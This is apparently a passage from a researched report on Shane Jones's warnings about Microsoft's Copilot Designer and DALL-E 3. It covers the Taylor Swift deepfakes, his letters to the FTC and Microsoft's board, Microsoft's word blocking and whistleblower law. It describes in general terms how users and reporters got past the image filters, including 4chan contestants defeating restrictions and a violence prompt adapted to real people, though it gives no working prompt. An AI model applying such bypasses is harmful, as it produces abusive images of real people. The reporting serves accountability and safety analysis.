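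The December warning is therefore weak as a prediction of what happened to Swift. A wording that gets violence past a filter may not work for nudity or a famous person's name, which other checks may catch. But McDuffie's prompt, which began with general violence, also worked for politicians and celebrities after some changes, so such a trick can be adapted from one kind of picture to another. It is unknown whether Jones's technique could have been adapted in the same way.

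His broader warning is much better supported. He argued that companies relied too heavily on filters that people could get around, and the 4chan contestants were getting around them every day. Fixing the flaw he reported would probably not have stopped them. Cristina López G. of Graphika told Bloomberg News that the contestants saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". People were still requesting deepfakes of Swift on January 30, the day Jones wrote to the lawmakers and a day after 404 Media reported Designer's new protections.

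Withdrawing the model would have done more. The first known Swift image appeared on January 6, about three weeks after the LinkedIn letter. If OpenAI had suspended DALL-E 3 when Jones asked, no one could have used it through OpenAI's or Microsoft's products to make that image. But the contestants could still have turned to other generators, and OpenAI would have had to take the model away from every user because of a flaw it says it could not confirm. Refusing was reasonable, but it was much less reasonable for Microsoft to leave Jones's offers of help unanswered for a month, when talking to him would have taken almost no effort.

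Jones's claim that Microsoft knew of the potential for abuse is also sound, although McDuffie's case supports it best. By December 5 the company had admitted in writing that a user had bypassed its safeguards, and McDuffie had used the same method to make violent pictures of real people. Microsoft therefore had reason to expect, a month before the first known Swift image, that others would try to make sexual pictures of real people the same way. Neither case shows that the company knew about the 4chan contest.

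### Reporting a flaw since then

An engineer with a similar discovery could now report it by selecting "AI derived harm" on a form. Microsoft's security staff may investigate reports of harmful content, including graphic sexual material and content that glorifies violence, but the company doesn't pay bounties for these reports or give them the severity ratings it gives to security flaws. Microsoft still refers people who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, as its security team did with Jones.

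The report might not qualify at OpenAI either. OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty excludes general bypasses of its content rules unless the researcher can demonstrate an effect on safety or abuse. Jones could have argued that violent pictures met that standard, but he would have had to persuade OpenAI. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't necessarily make it quicker to report it to another. Jones ran into both problems in the first nine days of December 2023.

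On November 5, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced another way for employees to raise concerns, the "Trusted Technology Review", in a memo to staff, according to HRKatha (2025). Employees can use it anonymously, and Microsoft's policy against retaliation covers them, as Neowin's *Microsoft now lets employees raise concerns anonymously* reported. The company introduced it after protests over the Israeli military's use of its cloud services, so there is little reason to credit Jones with the change. The review might have helped him with the deleted letter, but someone would still have had to test the technical flaw he reported.

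AIWI describes Jones as still working at Microsoft as an engineering manager. He wanted legal protection for employees like himself. In May 2025, more than a year after his letter, six senators from both parties introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and the Senate referred it to committee. Neither Murray nor Cantwell was among the six.

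## The March 2024 letters to the FTC and Microsoft's board

On March 6, 2024, Shane Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive advertising, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. He told both that Copilot Designer was producing harmful images for people who had not asked for them. This was a different complaint from the one he made in December 2023, when he reported a bypass that could do harm only if somebody deliberately used it. If he was right in March, a child making a picture for school could get a harmful image by accident, and suspending abusive users would not prevent that.

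### What the model added by itself

Jones's clearest example was the prompt "car accident". *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, his letter to the board committee with its attachments, describes one result as a woman kneeling in front of the car in only her underwear. Others showed women in lingerie sitting on the hood or walking past. *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech* (Higgins, 2024) reports that CNBC, the first outlet to cover the letters, confirmed that results for "pro choice" included a demon about to eat an infant and Darth Vader beside mutated infants.

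An image generator learns which things tend to appear together in its training pictures and fills in whatever a short prompt leaves open. A model that has seen many photographs of scantily dressed women posing with cars may add one to a picture of a crash. This is the most likely explanation, and Jones thought something similar, telling CNBC that his tests had given him an insight into "what the training dataset probably was". OpenAI had loosened its broad filter for sexual imagery before training DALL-E 3, so more pictures of this sort may have entered its training data.

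OpenAI knew about the problem before it released the model. In both letters, Jones quoted a passage from the DALL-E 3 system card acknowledging that benign prompts "could occasionally lead" to suggestive pictures, especially of women. One of OpenAI's examples was a prompt about a picnic in the park. But the passage describes an early version of the model. OpenAI then added the step that redraws a picture when the output classifier flags it. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate fell to 0.7 percent in the released version. Jones did not mention the improvement in either letter.

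The omission weakens his claim that the companies had left a known problem unsolved, but OpenAI's figure doesn't refute it, because OpenAI was testing its own system and Microsoft has not published a comparable rate for Copilot Designer. A low rate can also affect many people. If one ordinary picture in 10,000 came out this way, a service making a million pictures a day would produce 100 of them daily.

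Jones sent the board committee a link to more than 200 concerning images from Copilot Designer. They are good evidence that the tool kept making such pictures, but he didn't say how many images he had generated in total. The failure rate would be about 10 percent if he had generated 2,000 and about 0.1 percent if he had generated 200,000.

Some of his other examples were not innocent requests. Anyone who types "teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles" has asked for armed teenagers, and "teenagers 420 party", another prompt in CNBC's report, contains slang for cannabis. Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* noted that some of the results seemed less dangerous than others and that many resembled pictures easily found on social media. Microsoft could reasonably have refused these prompts, but they are weak evidence of what the model adds unasked, and "car accident" is much better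 evidence.

### From an internal post to two letters

Jones first tried to persuade his colleagues with a February 14 post on Viva Engage, Microsoft's internal social network, in a community for reaching senior leaders. He asked the company to take Copilot Designer off the market temporarily and repeated Satya Nadella's words about the Swift images, "we have to act". He acknowledged that the people who ran the product faced "an uphill battle" because of how OpenAI had trained the model, and he credited the tool with doing "a pretty good job" of detecting blood and widespread gun violence. The post drew more than 70,000 views.

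Jones also met the senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer and, the same month, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. When Microsoft would not withdraw the product, he suggested adding warnings to it and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+", but by his account Microsoft did neither.

Microsoft's decision to keep the product on sale was defensible, since most people presumably got the pictures they wanted, but leaving the age rating unchanged is harder to justify. A higher rating would have given parents accurate information while keeping the tool available to adults. Microsoft would have suffered little more than some embarrassment and the loss of some younger users.

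In his letter to Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, Jones asked the agency to educate the public, particularly parents and teachers who might recommend the tool for schoolwork, about the risks. He also hoped it would work with companies on safety and disclosure. He did not ask for an investigation or a ban, though some coverage suggested otherwise. Business Insider's *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on company's AI image generator* (2024) described him as asking the government to look into the tool's safety, and another outlet's headline described him as begging the FTC to stop it.

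He did, however, make an accusation that the FTC could have pursued. He wrote that Microsoft was marketing Copilot Designer as safe for everyone, "including children of any age", while knowing that it produced harmful images. A company that advertises a product as safe while hiding a known danger may be deceiving consumers. The app's rating supports the accusation better than his other evidence, a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot with the tagline "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." Most viewers probably took the tagline as a claim about where Copilot runs.

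The second letter went to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, chaired by Penny Pritzker. Jones asked for independent investigations into whether CELA had interfered with OpenAI's board by having him delete his December letter, and into why management kept marketing AI products without disclosing known risks. He also asked for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI problems and trained its staff to respond to them.

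### Five people and no tracking number

Jones gave the most detailed evidence for his request for a review. The Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's rules for AI, had an email address for questions and concerns. Jones wrote that this address forwarded messages to five employees. People who reported problems got no tracking number or promised response time, and as far as he could tell, nobody monitored the mailbox around the clock. After he had sent several reports there, a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office didn't forward reports about the product to the people who ran it.

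That last detail is the most damaging because a report can't lead to a fix if it never reaches the product team, even if five people can handle a lot of email. It also fits the way Microsoft's security staff had closed Jones's case in December. Microsoft's well-organized system for reporting security flaws didn't accept reports of harmful images, and the mailbox that did accept them didn't, according to Jones, pass them to the product team.

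Jones overstated the point in public when he told CNBC that an employee who saw the product spreading harmful images had "no place to report it", since he had used a reporting channel himself. In the letter, he made the more precise and convincing criticism that nobody could follow a report from its arrival to its resolution.

Microsoft replied that it was "committed to addressing any and all concerns employees have" and again pointed to its internal reporting channels, according to Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes*. In January the company had denied that Jones's bypass worked. In this statement it didn't dispute that Copilot Designer had made the pictures or respond to his description of the mailbox. A spokesperson also said that Microsoft had arranged meetings for Jones with its responsible AI staff, according to AIWI. The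 meetings show that the company had listened to him, but they hadn't produced the changes he wanted.

### What reporters got from the same tool

CNBC's reporters looked at Jones's collection and also used Copilot Designer themselves. They got similar pictures, which largely rules out his account or his way of testing as the cause.

Avram Piltch, an editor at Tom's Hardware, ran separate tests for the opinion piece *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*. He entered "Jewish boss" several times. Almost all the pictures showed stereotypical ultra-Orthodox men, some menacing and some playing with money, and one had pointed ears and an evil grin. Piltch gave no count, so his test has the same weakness as Jones's archive. But he used a different harmless prompt from Jones and got a different kind of offensive picture, so the problem evidently went beyond car crashes.

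Piltch also got the tool to make a pistol branded with Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. He had asked for the gun, and the image is more a copyright problem than a safety problem. It is informative, though, because Disney's characters were still appearing four months after Microsoft had responded to earlier Disney pictures. In November 2023 the company changed the generator's rules to block certain terms, according to OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023).

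### Blocking a word and correcting a model

Microsoft responded to the March reports in the same way. By Friday, March 8, two days after the letters, it had blocked several of the prompts in CNBC's reporting. The table combines the findings of Jones and CNBC with CNBC's later checks, as The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) and Neowin reported them.

| Prompt or subject | Earlier result | Result by March 8 |
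|---|---|---|
| "pro choice" | Demons and mutated infants | Blocked |
| Teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles | Photorealistic children with rifles | Refused |
| Cannabis slang | Underage drinking and drug use | "four twenty" blocked |
| "car accident" | Sexualized women beside wrecked cars | Still worked, with gory results |
| Disney characters | Elsa in scenes of war | Still worked |

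The refusals suggest how Microsoft did this. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports that a request for a "pro choice person" returned a notice that some words "may be automatically blocked", which is consistent with a list of forbidden terms. The request for armed teenagers got a reply about "my ethical principles", which reads more like the chatbot declining. Both checks act before DALL-E 3 draws anything, so neither changes what the model would have drawn.

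CNBC tried a synonym for "car accident" and got women in revealing, lacy clothing on top of wrecked cars. Windows Central tried the same synonym and got a refusal, then reworded the request slightly and got several pictures, none with women like these. Blocking every phrase for a crash would be tedious and would turn away people with good reasons to want a picture of one. Similar images of women might still turn up when people ask for pictures of garages or car washes.

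Word blocking also puts the burden on the wrong person. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that the notice for a blocked prompt warned that further violations "may lead to automatic suspension of your access". That warning makes sense for the 4chan contestants, but a student who typed "pro life" for a school project had done nothing wrong, since the ugly pictures came from the model.

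Correcting the model means changing what it draws when the prompt doesn't specify. OpenAI could have retrained it on different pictures, but that takes far longer than two days and can introduce new biases, as OpenAI's broad filters had done. Microsoft's quicker option was a stricter output classifier. This is also difficult, because a woman in lingerie may be acceptable in a clothing advertisement but is absurd in a picture of a car crash. A classifier given only the picture can't distinguish the two cases, so it needs the prompt as well.

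Newer systems are better equipped to do that. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that build on those of the previous version. In that version, according to OpenAI, a model trained to reason about content policies checked both the request and the finished picture.

Microsoft could also have followed Google's example, as Jones urged. In February 2024, after Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of people, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform, Google stopped it from generating any images of people while it worked on the problem. The same step would have stopped Copilot Designer from putting women in images of car crashes without withdrawing the whole product. It would also have blocked harmless requests, such as a birthday card with a person on it, which may be why Microsoft preferred to block a few phrases.

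A reporter cannot tell from a few tries whether a repair has worked. If 5 percent of crash pictures include a sexualized woman, someone who makes four pictures has an 81 percent chance (0.95^4) of seeing none, so Windows Central's clean results are weak evidence of improvement. To be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs roughly 300 pictures in a row without a sexualized woman, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Microsoft could have run that test in an afternoon, but it told CNBC only that it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place".

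### What became of his requests

The FTC confirmed to O'Brien that it had received the letter and declined to comment further. No public action followed, and AIWI found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board had acted on any of Jones's requests. There is also no public sign that Congress or Washington State's attorney general took up his case. The FTC or the board may have acted privately, since the FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential and a board committee can question managers in private. But Jones had asked the FTC to inform the public, which it could not have done in secret.

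Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market, and Jones doesn't appear to have announced any answer from its board. His later public remarks, as AIWI records them, concern the separate bypass for which OpenAI thanked him. He said OpenAI valued independent researchers and had taken his feedback into account.

Microsoft's procedures have since moved toward what Jones wanted. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes 13 standard plans for responding to AI incidents and an updated whistleblower policy that covers AI concerns. The company's security response center received more than 11,000 reports in 2025 and opened full AI safety or security cases for more than 600 of them. It classified 13 percent of those cases, or about 80, as "AI-derived harm", the category for reports like Jones's, and another 7.4 percent as "not a safety harm".

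These figures suggest that Microsoft now sorts and counts such reports, which is an improvement on a shared mailbox. They don't show how long a case takes or whether the person who reported it hears back. The company's responsible AI leaders also brief the board committee Jones wrote to, but he had asked for independent investigators, and a briefing by the people who run the program doesn't replace an independent investigation.

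### Whether the law would cover him now

California's SB 53, the best-known American law on reporting dangers from advanced AI, would almost certainly not have covered Jones's report. The law, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. DALL-E 3 was OpenAI's model, and training an image generator in 2023 would have taken far fewer operations.

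The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle to protection under SB 53. The law protects employees who report violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", such as an AI-assisted biological attack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Images of sexualized women in car crashes fall far below this threshold, as do the Swift images. For the same reason, they would not count as "critical safety incidents", which companies must report to the state within 15 days.

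Jones's job would also have been a problem, because SB 53's AI-specific protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Jones tested Copilot Designer on his own initiative, and Microsoft told Axios that he belonged to none of its red teams. The law also protects disclosures only to particular recipients, which include federal authorities such as the FTC and certain people inside the company, but not the public. Jones published his December letter on LinkedIn and, according to CNN, posted the FTC letter there too.

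Older, more general laws come closer to protecting Jones. California protects employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of state or federal law, and a complaint that an employer is deceiving consumers could qualify. But Jones lives in Washington State, where courts let employees sue if they are fired for exposing their employer's misconduct, and Microsoft didn't fire him. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would fit his case better because it covers substantial and specific dangers to public safety without requiring a catastrophe. He would still have had to persuade a court that offensive pictures were such a danger.

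Protection from retaliation would also have solved only part of Jones's problem. He kept his job and could write to whomever he liked, apart from the order to delete one post, but nobody had a duty to answer him. SB 53 creates such a duty by requiring large frontier developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and to update them monthly on the investigation. Monthly updates are close to what Jones wanted from the Office of Responsible AI, but the law requires them only for reports about catastrophic risks or violations of the law itself.
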